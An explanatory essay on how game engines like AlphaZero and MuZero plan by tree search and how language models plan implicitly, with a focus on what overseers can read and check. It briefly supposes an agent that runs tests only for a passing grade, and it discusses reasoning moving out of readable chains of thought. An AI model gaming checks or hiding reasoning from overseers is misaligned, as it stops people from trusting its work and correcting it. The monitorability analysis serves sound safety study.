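# Explicit tree search in game engines and implicit planning in language models: which safety lessons carry over

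## Where a machine's planning can take place

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by working out its likely consequences. Chess and Go programs plan by explicit search. To choose a move, they run a programmed procedure that generates, scores and compares possible futures. Anyone with access to the program can log this procedure and read the log. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and AI agents, also act in ways that look planned, though no programmer gave them a planning procedure. Their planning happens somewhere in the numbers inside the network or in text they write before answering, and it does not follow a known algorithm in either case.

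People who work on AI safety care about comparing game engines with language models because the engines became superhuman first. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. General-purpose models are only now getting to that stage. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes machine intelligence as "starting to exceed that of humans in transformative ways". Engines therefore offer nearly three decades of experience with machines that outperform the people who check their work. How much of that experience applies to language models is an open question. A chess engine has fixed rules, a full view of the board and a score that its programmers defined, and it does much of its planning in a different place from a language model.

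### One chess move, four ways of choosing it

In an average chess position, the player to move has roughly 30 legal moves. The game tree is a branching diagram of every way the game could continue, with a position at each node and a legal move on each branch. At 30 moves per position, two moves by each side make 810,000 different lines of play, and three moves by each side make 729 million.

No program can follow all those lines to the end of the game, so it needs some way of deciding which moves deserve attention and how good a position is when the line breaks off. A policy does the former: it gives each available move a probability. A value does the latter: it is the expected result from a position, usually on a scale where a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. AlphaZero, the program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General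 Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built at the AI company DeepMind, gets both from one neural network:

(**p**, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position, θ stands for the network's learned weights, **p** is the list of move probabilities and v is the value. The part of the network that outputs **p** is the policy network, and the part that outputs v is the value network. Some other programs use a separate network for each.

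**A programmed tree search.** AlphaZero picks its move by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of moves one simulation at a time, using a neural network to guide which moves it explores and to evaluate positions. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it played in a 100-game match without losing a game. The search leaves a good record, including a visit count for every move, which is the number of simulations that passed through it. An engineer can also extract the principal variation from the tree, which is the sequence of best moves the search expects from both sides.

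That record doesn't explain the network's evaluations. A log may show that a position received a value of 0.4, but not why, or whether 0.4 stands for 40% wins and the rest draws or for 70% wins and 30% losses. Some trees are harder to read than AlphaZero's. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero, which searches without being given the rules of the game. It learns its own model of what each move leads to, and nothing in its training requires the nodes of its tree to match real board positions. The moves along a branch can still be identified, but the "positions" between them are lists of numbers.

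**A single forward pass.** A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, through a fixed number of layers in an ordinary transformer (the type of network behind most language models). In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well transformers can play chess using forward passes alone. They took positions from 10 million human games, had Stockfish score every legal move, and trained transformers to predict the scores. The scoring would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. The trained network estimates White's winning chances for each legal move, using one pass per move. The program then plays the move with the highest estimate, without ever generating the opponent's reply.

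In amortized planning, the work of looking ahead is done during training, and the trained network maps a situation directly to a good action. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, contrasts this with tree search, which builds its tree when it has to choose a move, whereas an amortized system generalizes from solutions it encountered earlier.

The largest of these chess networks reached a grandmaster-level Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Elo is a scale of playing strength computed from game results, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points. A rating depends heavily on the opponents, and the same network was rated only 2299 against other programs.

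In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in a single forward pass. They base this on a result in complexity theory about Markov decision processes, the standard model of making choices in sequence when outcomes are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve the general problem of planning in such a process. The result concerns exact solutions to every case, though, and a network can play one game well by approximation, as the Lichess rating shows.

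**Repeated hidden passes.** A network can also work over the position several times before it outputs anything. In a recurrent-depth design, also called a looped transformer, some of the layers run repeatedly, and each round starts from the numbers the previous round produced. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that gets extra computation this way, whereas most reasoning models get it by writing more text.

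Looping could let a model do more planning for the chess move without producing any more text to read. Much depends on the number of rounds. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), an essay on looped models, endorses the view that a 32-layer network run twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer network run once. Its concern is that someone could raise the number of rounds much further.

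A language model can plan in its **chain of thought**, the text it writes before giving its answer. Asked for a chess move, for example, it may write that taking the pawn loses the knight and that castling looks safe before it names its choice. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are typically words or pieces of words, and each new token takes a forward pass. Every token the model writes becomes input for the next pass, so the text serves as working memory as well as a record.

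Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that the text a standard transformer writes is a bottleneck. Results from the late layers can get back to the early layers only through written tokens, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to appear in the text. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a system can do between one readable point and the next. For four models in Google's Gemma 3 family, they calculated upper bounds on this depth of between 4,490 and 11,662 elementary operations. Those figures look large partly because the method counts very small steps. Adding four numbers, for example, takes two steps.

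The argument establishes that long reasoning must pass through the text, but the text may still be incomplete or misleading, and a plan short enough to fit inside one pass need not appear in it at all. The amount of reasoning that fits inside one pass also grows as models improve. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models are becoming much smarter "even without using verbalized reasoning at all", which suggests that models no longer need to write out some of the reasoning they once did.

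Real systems combine these ways of planning. AlphaZero's search runs a forward pass at each new position it evaluates, so amortized planning guides which parts of the tree it explores. A reasoning model runs thousands of forward passes in one chain of thought. Millidge describes step-by-step prompting as a way to get a very basic form of direct planning from an amortized system. That seems fair, but the text is not a record of a search, because no program makes the model list its alternatives, score them all or choose the highest-scoring one.

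### From AlphaGo to looped language models

Deep Blue and its successors relied on fast search and on evaluation rules that experts tuned by hand. Good evaluation rules had proved hard to write for Go, which also has many more possible moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced AlphaGo, which combined policy and value networks with tree search and learned partly from the games of human experts. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go purely by playing against itself. In December 2017, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Starting from random play and given only the rules, it reached superhuman strength in all three games within 24 hours of training. MuZero, introduced in November 2019, was not given the rules. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record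 on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games.

Planning developed differently in language models. Researchers had been prompting them to write out intermediate steps since about 2022, and in September 2024 OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to use its chain of thought productively. Developers now call such systems reasoning models. Recurrent depth reached a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, in September 2026. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used it in part of GPT-6 Astra, and that the company's researchers said they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible.

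Over the decade, designers removed human knowledge from the best-known game programs but kept the explicit search tree. Language models never had such a tree, and the newest designs can do more of their work before producing any text.

### What an overseer may want

Asking whether a planning system is "transparent" can easily produce an answer to the wrong question. Someone responsible for the system may want to read its plan, know what goal the plan serves, or trust the system in new situations, and achieving one of these does not guarantee the others.

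An overseer reads a system's plan to see, preferably before the system acts, what it is about to do and which alternatives it passed over. For AlphaZero, the visit counts and the principal variation provide much of this information. For a language model, the overseer relies on the chain of thought and the actions, and monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from them what the system is doing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether a record is readable by checking whether people can answer questions about the system's reasoning from that record alone. This test would suit a search log equally well.

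Reading a plan's steps is not enough to determine its purpose. AlphaZero's programmers fixed the goal when they wrote the rule that scores a finished game. In the middle of a game, however, most lines in the search stop long before checkmate, so the search relies on v, which the network learned and may have learned badly. A running language model has no scoring rule to consult. Training has shaped its aims indirectly, and different aims can produce the same plan. An agent told to repair software will run the tests whether it wants working code or only a passing grade. Pachocki separates goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to accomplish its assigned task, from value alignment, which is whether it follows general principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict. A list of intended steps may not show whether an AI is aligned in either sense.

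Researchers look for planning inside a network using interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally. The two most important tools for this are probes and causal interventions. A probe is a small model trained to read specific information from the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. For example, researchers might test whether the activations in the middle of a chess network reveal the move it would play two turns later. If a probe can predict that move in new positions, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can make a causal intervention, which means changing the activations directly and checking whether the network's output changes too.

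Whether a system can be trusted on unfamiliar inputs depends on its robustness, and some inputs are more unfamiliar than others. Only 14.7% of the ordinary test positions that Ruoss and colleagues used also appeared in the training data, mostly from the first moves of the game, so most of the boards were new to their network. The new boards still came from the same sort of human games as the training set. Positions that an opponent has constructed to fool the network are a much harder test, and good results on ordinary positions give little assurance about them. A readable plan does not help much either, since an engine whose value network misjudges a trap will log a clear, highly rated line of play that leads straight into it. Language models face a broader version of this problem. Pachocki calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment, because more capable models end up working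 in environments that are less and less like their training environments.

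## How Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move

AlphaZero's search starts from the current board position, called the root, and adds positions to its tree one at a time. Each round, called a simulation, starts at the root and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. The network gives that position a value, which the program uses to update its record of every move along the way. When the program runs out of time or reaches its simulation limit, it plays the move it has explored most.

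The name "Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling. Older programs of this type estimated the value of a new position by playing random moves from there to the end of the game, often many times, and averaging the results. AlphaZero gets the value from its network instead, but its search is still called Monte Carlo tree search.

### The four steps of a simulation

For each move a from a position s, the tree stores three numbers. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the policy network gives the move before any search. N(s,a) is the visit count. Q(s,a) is the mean value, for the player making the move, of all the positions that the search has reached through it.

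A simulation begins with selection. At the root, and at each position below it, the program follows the move with the highest score on this rule:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the position, and c is a number that the programmers choose. Q(s,a) is higher for moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is large when the policy network gives a move a high prior and the search has seldom tried it. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries that move and grows slightly each time it tries a different move from the same position. The search therefore eventually tries every move whose prior is above zero.

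In the version that Schrittwieser and colleagues give for MuZero, c grows with the number of visits. It starts at 1.25, reaches about 1.29 after 800 visits and would be almost 7 after five million, so a very long search explores more widely than a short one.

The next step, expansion, begins when the selected move leads to a position that isn't in the tree. The program uses the rules of the game to work out that position, then adds it to the tree along with its legal moves, each with a visit count of zero.

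In the evaluation step, the network runs once on the new position. Its move probabilities become the priors for the moves available there, and its value v becomes the result of the simulation. If the new position ends the game, the program instead scores it by the rules as a win, draw or loss.

The last step is backup, in which the program goes back up the path and updates each move on it:

Q(s,a) ← (N(s,a) · Q(s,a) + v) / (N(s,a) + 1)

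N(s,a) ← N(s,a) + 1

This is the formula for adding one more number to an average. The sign of v flips at each level because a position worth 0.6 to White is worth −0.6 to Black.

In match play, AlphaZero chooses the root move with the most visits, even if another has a higher mean value. One or two overly high evaluations can give a move a high mean, but it collects thousands of visits only if it keeps scoring well. During training, the program varies its games by picking moves at random in proportion to their visit counts and adding noise to the priors at the root. The network then learns to predict the visit counts.

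### A worked example

Suppose the player to move can only castle or sacrifice a knight. The policy network gives castling a prior of 0.8 and the sacrifice 0.2. Every position the search finds after castling has a value of 0.1, and every position after the sacrifice has a value of 0.6. Real values would vary, but fixed ones simplify the arithmetic. In this example, c is 1, unvisited moves have a Q of 0, and the root's count N(s) starts at 1, because starting at 0 would make all the bonuses zero and the first choice a tie.

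On the first simulation, castling scores 0 + 0.8 × √1 / 1 = 0.8 and the sacrifice scores 0.2, so the search explores castling. The next ten go like this:

| Simulation | Score of castling | Score of sacrifice | Explored | Visits so far (castling–sacrifice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | castling | 1–0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.28 | castling | 2–0 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.35 | castling | 3–0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | castling | 4–0 |
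| 5 | 0.46 | 0.45 | castling | 5–0 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.49 | sacrifice | 5–1 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.86 | sacrifice | 5–2 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.79 | sacrifice | 5–3 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.75 | sacrifice | 5–4 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.73 | sacrifice | 5–5 |
| 11 | 0.54 | 0.71 | sacrifice | 5–6 |

The first five simulations all go to castling, even though the sacrifice is the better move. By the sixth, castling's bonus has shrunk enough that the sacrifice scores higher, with 0.2 × √6 = 0.49 against 0.1 + 0.8 × √6 / 6 = 0.43. The network then evaluates the sacrifice at 0.6, and the search keeps choosing it. The sacrifice takes the lead on the eleventh simulation, with 6 visits to 5. The search returns to castling on the eighteenth, and by then the count is 12 to 5.

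A program that stopped after five simulations would have castled. The outcome also depends heavily on the prior. If the sacrifice had a prior of 0.05 and castling 0.95, the search would first try the sacrifice on simulation 30. With priors of 0.01 and 0.99, it would first try it on simulation 261. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training, so it would still have found the sacrifice. But in a real position, dozens of moves share those 800 simulations, and the good move may be several levels down the tree.

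Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured this effect in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. They collected puzzles in which the network's top choice was wrong although one of its middle layers had favoured the right move. The engine still found the right move given enough search. It needed less search when the researchers took the priors from the second-to-last layer, which rated the right move more highly on these puzzles. Search can therefore correct a policy network, but the correction takes longer the more strongly the network favours the wrong move.

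### Reading and controlling the search

After eleven simulations, a log of the example would show the two priors, the visit counts of 5 and 6, and the mean values of 0.1 and 0.6. It would also contain all the lines that the search tried and dropped, and the principal variation, which an engineer gets by starting at the root and following the most-visited move at each level. The program chooses the sacrifice solely by comparing visit counts, so the log contains the whole reason for the choice, and anyone who has the counts can repeat the comparison and get the same answer.

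The record of rejected moves needs more careful reading, because a low visit count can mean either that the search found a move weak or that it barely examined the move. In the example, castling has five visits and a known mean value. If the search had stopped after simulation five, the sacrifice would have had no visits, and the log would contain only its prior of 0.2. An overseer who saw the sacrifice listed among the rejected moves might wrongly assume that the program had evaluated it and found a flaw. The end of the principal variation has a similar weakness, because visits decrease with depth and the last few moves may rest on a single evaluation each.

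Operators can set the search budget directly, and they can interrupt the program at any point and still get a usable move. They also control which moves the program can consider. AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the others, and an operator could use the same mechanism to rule out a legal move. The program then couldn't play that move, whatever the network's output.

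The operator can also change the rule that scores finished games, but must retrain the value network for the change to take full effect. Suppose an operator wants AlphaZero to avoid draws and changes the score of a draw from 0 to −1. The search applies the new score only where it reaches the end of a game. Everywhere else, it uses the value network, which learned from games in which a draw counted as 0.

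The log of a search is too large for a person to read in full. At the speed of its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero could examine 4.8 million positions in one minute, the time allowed per move. In practice, people look at summaries such as the visit counts at the root and the principal variation.

More fundamentally, the log doesn't show why the network assigned the values it did. An engineer can trace the sacrifice's mean of 0.6 down the tree to the positions whose values were averaged, but no further. Those values may reflect the exposed king, or just some pattern that tended to accompany winning in the network's training games, and the tree would look the same in either case.

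### Explaining a search to people

A small research field tries to turn such trees into explanations. Baier and Kaisers proposed it in *Explainable Search* because search-based programs can't explain or summarise their plans, which limits how far people can trust them when the stakes are high. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* why the method needs explaining despite keeping such a complete record. The tree holds relatively little information, and most of that is hard to put into a form that people can read.

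Their program collects additional statistics during the search and inserts them into sentence templates, so it can report, for example, that a move leads to a proven win in two turns. One of their sample explanations comes from Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The engine chose a move with an estimated 54.91% chance of winning, although 95 other moves had higher estimates, the highest being 100%. According to the explanation, the engine chose the move because of another statistic, which measures how well a move does when it appears anywhere in a simulation.

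The explanation correctly describes how the program reached its move, but it wouldn't help a Gomoku player much. The engine had run 4,671 simulations across 221 possible moves, including 1,111 for the move it chose, so the 100% estimate probably came from a handful of lucky simulations. The explanation leaves this out, though a player would need to know it.

Other researchers let people ask questions. *Enabling MCTS explainability for sequential planning through computation tree logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) translates a question into a formal logical statement, checks the statement against the tree, and uses templates to put the result into words. In a survey of 82 people, participants clearly preferred these explanations to the alternatives. Preference is a weak test for safety purposes, because people can like an explanation that misleads them. The logical check is more valuable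 because it ties the answer to what the tree contains. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the logic and adds a language model so that users can phrase their questions freely.

*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) drops the logic, because experts have to rewrite it whenever the task changes. Instead, a language model reads the question, finds the relevant part of the tree and writes the answer. If the search barely explored the move in question, the system first runs more simulations from that point. This allows it to answer questions about moves the search never looked at, but the new simulations produce evidence that the program didn't have when it made its choice, so the user learns whether the move was good rather than why the program passed it over.

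Lu and colleagues tried the system on FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent crosses slippery ice while avoiding holes. They wrote 21 questions. The language model identified the right position in 20 of them but the right action in only 15, and 15 of the final explanations mentioned all the key evidence. They call the results preliminary and haven't yet tested the explanations on users.

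In their one printed example, the language model is asked why the agent went left. It gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next, even though the tree was available to check. An overseer who relies on a language model to describe a search is exposed to errors from both the model and the search, and would be wise to have a program compare every figure with the log.

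### MuZero and the learned model

Every node in AlphaZero's search tree is a real game position, because the rules of the game produce it. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, AlphaZero's search uses the rules to determine which position follows from a move, which moves are legal, and when the game is over. MuZero doesn't have the rules, so it uses a learned model for all three.

The model has three parts. A representation function h turns the current board or screen o into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers:

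s⁰ = h(o)

A dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state:

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

A prediction function f then supplies the move probabilities and the value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position:

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The search repeats the same four steps, except that g replaces the rules during expansion. Training unrolls the model for five steps along recorded games and adjusts it until the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities match the recorded ones.

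MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root, where it has access to the real game. Deeper in the tree, it may explore illegal moves and continue past the end of the game. The designers expected the network to learn to disregard moves that never appeared in training and to keep the value the same once a game is over.

Two groups have studied how accurate the learned model is. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports on 80 agents trained on three simple tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout). The researchers compared the model's predicted rewards for a series of actions with the real environment's rewards. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew as the horizon lengthened, even for the kind of behaviour that the model had been trained on. They were also larger for action sequences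 that the agent was unlikely to choose.

He and colleagues then removed the policy network's guidance, so the search treated all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the value network with random playouts inside the model, so that success would depend on the model itself. The search still worked to some extent on the pole task, though much worse than a search with the true rules, and it failed completely on the other two tasks. They conclude that MuZero's policy prior saves time, as in AlphaZero, and also keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is accurate.

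An overseer reading a MuZero log will often want to know what the program predicted would follow an unusual move that it didn't play, but the model is least reliable on those branches.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) examines the hidden states by training MuZero together with a decoder, an extra network that turns each hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. Adding the decoder changed playing strength little. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few steps and blurry by step 20. The decoded Atari screens were less accurate, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder couldn't recover the ball even from the current screen. The decoder itself may cause some of the blur, so a bad picture doesn't prove that the information is missing from the hidden state.

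They also decoded an entire Gomoku search tree. Some branches included moves onto occupied points, and others continued after one side had won. In one of these, White completed five in a row after Black had done so, and the value still correctly favoured Black. On average, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

Guei and colleagues attribute much of the program's strong play, despite its flawed model, to averaging. In Go the model's errors were too high at some positions and too low at others, so they largely cancelled out in Q. In Pong the errors were consistently in one direction, so averaging didn't reduce them, but they stayed small enough for the program to keep getting the best possible score.

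More search helps only where the learned model is accurate enough. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero in Go matched a search that used the true rules, even with about 100 times the thinking time it had in training. Across the Atari games, performance levelled off at around 100 simulations. Guei and colleagues, using much smaller networks, found that play in Breakout and Ms. Pacman got worse once the search ran to thousands of simulations. An operator therefore can't assume that more search makes a planner with a learned model safer or stronger.

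### Narrow traps

Averaging can make a bad move look good even when the rules are perfectly known. Suppose a move allows the opponent 30 replies, of which 29 leave the player slightly better off, at 0.1, and one wins for the opponent, at −1. Any competent opponent will play the winning reply, so the move is really worth −1. If the search has visited each reply once, however, the move's mean value is about 0.06. As the simulations continue, the search visits the winning reply more often and the mean falls towards −1, but the simulation budget may run out before the mean falls far enough to rule out the move.

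Conventional chess engines use minimax instead of averaging. Minimax assumes that each side always plays its best reply, so a single refutation is enough to reject a move. Silver and colleagues point out, however, that minimax carries the largest evaluation error in a branch up to the root, whereas averaging would dilute it. They suggest this is why averaging suits a neural network, whose evaluations are powerful but sometimes wrong in strange ways.

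Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied how often such traps occur and whether sampling search finds them. They define a trap as a position, reached by one bad move, in which the opponent can force a win. Its level is the length of the forced win, counting both sides' moves, so a minimax search that looks one move further than the level will always find it. In 200 grandmaster games, about 12% of the positions after 47 moves (counting both sides) contained a trap of level 5 or less.

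The researchers then ran UCT, the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search before AlphaZero. UCT has no policy network, and its exploration bonus depends only on visit counts. They let it examine as many positions as minimax would need to find the trap. Since the trap move loses by force, its value should have been close to −1. On a board with a level-5 trap, UCT scored that move at −0.066, only 0.01 below the move it rated highest, which scored −0.056.

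Searching more positions didn't reliably help. When the researchers started UCT inside the trap and gave it ten times as many positions as minimax needed, it recognised the level-3 trap, but its estimates for levels 5 and 7 mostly stayed above −0.15, although it found the level-7 trap in some runs. The histograms of search depth suggest that UCT was following long, promising lines when the forced win was closer to the root. With a level-5 trap on the board, it spent nearly 70% of its time more than five moves deep.

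These results fit the history of computer chess. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman noted in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) that attempts to repeat UCT's Go success in other games, such as chess, had failed. AlphaZero succeeded at chess in 2017 with the same basic search. The difference was the network, which can give a refutation a high prior, so that the search explores it early, or immediately give the trapped position a low value. AlphaZero's unbeaten match against Stockfish suggests that its network detected most of the traps that matter in chess. The search still averages values, however, so it remains vulnerable to traps the network misses.

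More search can even make the decision worse. Researchers first noticed this in the 1980s, using minimax on artificial games, and named it lookahead pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) showed in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that UCT can suffer from it too. They built a family of games in which every position is either won or lost, with a setting for how often a wrong move throws away a win. At the harshest setting, where every move except the best one loses, they proved that UCT gets worse with more search, even with a perfect evaluation of every position, as long as its exploration constant c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), where N is the number of positions searched.

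That condition is extreme, because a search of 1,000 positions would need a c of about 8,500, while the constant that worked best in the 2010 chess experiments was 0.4. With c that large, the search spreads its visits almost evenly and hardly uses their results, so the proof is weak evidence about a well-tuned engine. Stronger evidence comes from experiments by Nguyen and Ramanujan, who found signs of the same problem in a range of games from the family. They also checked how closely real chess resembles the harsh setting. In 40–50% of the positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed which side was winning, according to a deep Stockfish search.

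Ramanujan and colleagues expected shallow traps, meaning short forced wins, to be very rare in Go, because territory across the whole board decides the result and games seldom end abruptly. Superhuman Go programs turned out to have a different weakness. Opponents exploit it with cyclic attacks, which are built around a ring of stones whose danger the network misjudges.

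## How planning is compressed into network weights

AlphaZero trains its network to predict the move probabilities produced by tree search, which are usually better than the network's initial ones. After millions of games, the network's initial probabilities reflect the results of many past searches, although its weights don't store the search trees.

### From visit counts to priors

For each position in its training games, AlphaZero records the visit shares **π**, meaning each root move's visits divided by the total. When a game ends, the rules give a result z of +1, 0 or −1 for the player who was to move. Silver and colleagues then adjust the weights θ to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit these records:

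l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. The second, called cross-entropy, multiplies each move's visit share by the logarithm of its probability and is smallest when **p** equals **π**. The last term discourages large weights, and its c is unrelated to the exploration constant in the search.

In the two-move example, the search visited castling five times and the sacrifice six times. The training target for the sacrifice is 6/11, or about 0.55, while the policy network had given it 0.20. The cross-entropy for this position is 0.98 and would fall to 0.69 if the network matched the target, so training raises the sacrifice's probability. A single update raises it only a little, because the same weights are also used for every other position.

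The improved prior then changes the next search. Suppose that training brings the network all the way to its target each time, and that every search again runs for eleven simulations:

| Round | Prior of sacrifice | Visits (castling–sacrifice) | New target for sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 5–6 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2–9 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0–11 | 1.00 |

In the first round, the search takes six simulations to try the sacrifice. In the second, it tries the sacrifice first, and by the third it no longer explores castling. This does no harm here, but if castling led to a strong continuation, a search this short would never find it. AlphaZero reduces this risk by adding noise to the root priors during training.

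The value network learns from the results of games, not from the search's mean values. If the player sacrifices the knight and wins, training pulls v for that position towards +1, even if the opponent blundered forty moves later. Such accidents matter less as the number of games grows, and AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and only 64 newer ones to train the networks, so most of the hardware went into planning whose results the network would later reproduce with little computation.

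### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a training loop called expert iteration. The expert is a tree search, which is slow but finds good moves, and the apprentice is a network that learns to imitate it. The apprentice plays games to generate positions, the expert searches each one, and the results become training data for a new apprentice. The new apprentice then guides the next expert's search.

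One experiment used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. One network learned to predict the move that the search chose, and another learned to match the visit shares, the fraction of the search's visits that went to each move. Both networks failed to predict the search's choice about 47% of the time, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training on them penalises the network less for confusing those moves and more for mistakes that matter.

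After training on more data, including positions from its own games, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, which ran 10,000 simulations per move. Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide the search, and this combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. A plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%, so in this case guidance from a network improved play far more than extra search did.

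Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out mathematically what the search adds in each round. AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the probability distribution **y** that makes this quantity as large as possible:

**q** · **y** − λ KL(**p**, **y**)

Here **q** lists the moves' mean values, so **q** · **y** is the average value of a move drawn from **y**. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far **y** departs from the network's prior **p**. Maximizing value minus such a penalty is called regularized policy optimization. The penalty's weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so a longer search relies less on the prior and more on the values.

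In the example, the exact solution gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.65 after eleven simulations and 0.94 after 800. The sacrifice's share of visits after eleven simulations is only 0.55, because visits come one at a time and lag behind the values. Grill and colleagues built a version of AlphaZero that uses the exact solution, and it outperformed the original, especially when the search ran few simulations.

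### What the network doesn't keep

The policy network's target for the sacrifice is 6/11. It doesn't include the mean value of 0.6 that led the search to favor the move, or any of the lines the search tried and dropped. An engineer who wants those reasons has to run a new search, which may differ from the ones that shaped the weights.

A network that imitates a search also loses some accuracy. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) studied a Leela Chess Zero network that had learned from visit counts but had to play without search. They point out that visit shares are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that doesn't search. The training games were also played with search, so a network playing without it reaches somewhat different kinds of positions.

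Further reinforcement learning on games the network played without search raised its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%. This training improved its ranking of moves that search had already taught it to consider. Most of the gain came from puzzles where it had ranked the right move second or third, and it learned no solution to which it had originally given a probability below about 5%.

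### How language models learn instead

Language models are usually trained without a search tree. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in human text. The loss is again cross-entropy, but the target puts all its probability on the token the writer used. If a chess book recommends the sacrifice, the model learns to predict the sacrifice, with no visit share to show how close castling came to being chosen. If the writer planned before writing, the text contains the result but often little of what the writer rejected.

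Reinforcement learning on outcomes comes next. The model writes a whole attempt at a task, a program or another model scores it, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, lists pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment as the research behind the model.

An outcome gives much less information about each decision than a search does. A model that gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.20 tries it in about one game in five, and each game gives one result for all its moves. AlphaZero's search compares both options before it plays either. Miłosz and colleagues note that reinforcement learning of this kind can reward only moves that the model samples, so if a move's probability falls to zero, no later result can raise it.

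Developers often add a penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model, which makes the objective resemble the one Grill and colleagues found in tree search. But the two penalties measure departure in opposite directions. In tree search, the penalty grows without limit if the new policy drops a move that the prior favoured. The usual penalty for language models allows the model to drop options, and mainly discourages adopting ones to which the earlier version gave very low probability.

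Explicit tree search is less practical for language models than for board games. Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* notes that explicit planning has been extremely effective in narrow, known domains such as board games, but works poorly when there are very many possible actions or when much is hidden or random. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and no set of rules specifies how a user or a website will respond.

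Anyone who doubts a chess network's move can run a search from the same position and see whether it picks the same move. Overseers of a language model have no comparable way to check its answers, except in tasks where a program can verify the result.

### How many steps fit into one pass

A network has a limited number of sequential steps in which to apply what it has learned. Each layer of a transformer takes the previous layer's output as input. A layer can do many computations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the network can perform for each token.

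*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a circuit of simple gates can simulate a transformer, with each gate checking whether the number of 1s among its inputs passes some threshold. As the input gets longer, the circuit gets larger but no deeper. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰. If widely believed conjectures are right, these circuits cannot solve systems of linear equations, decide whether a logical formula can be true, or solve AI planning problems in their general form.

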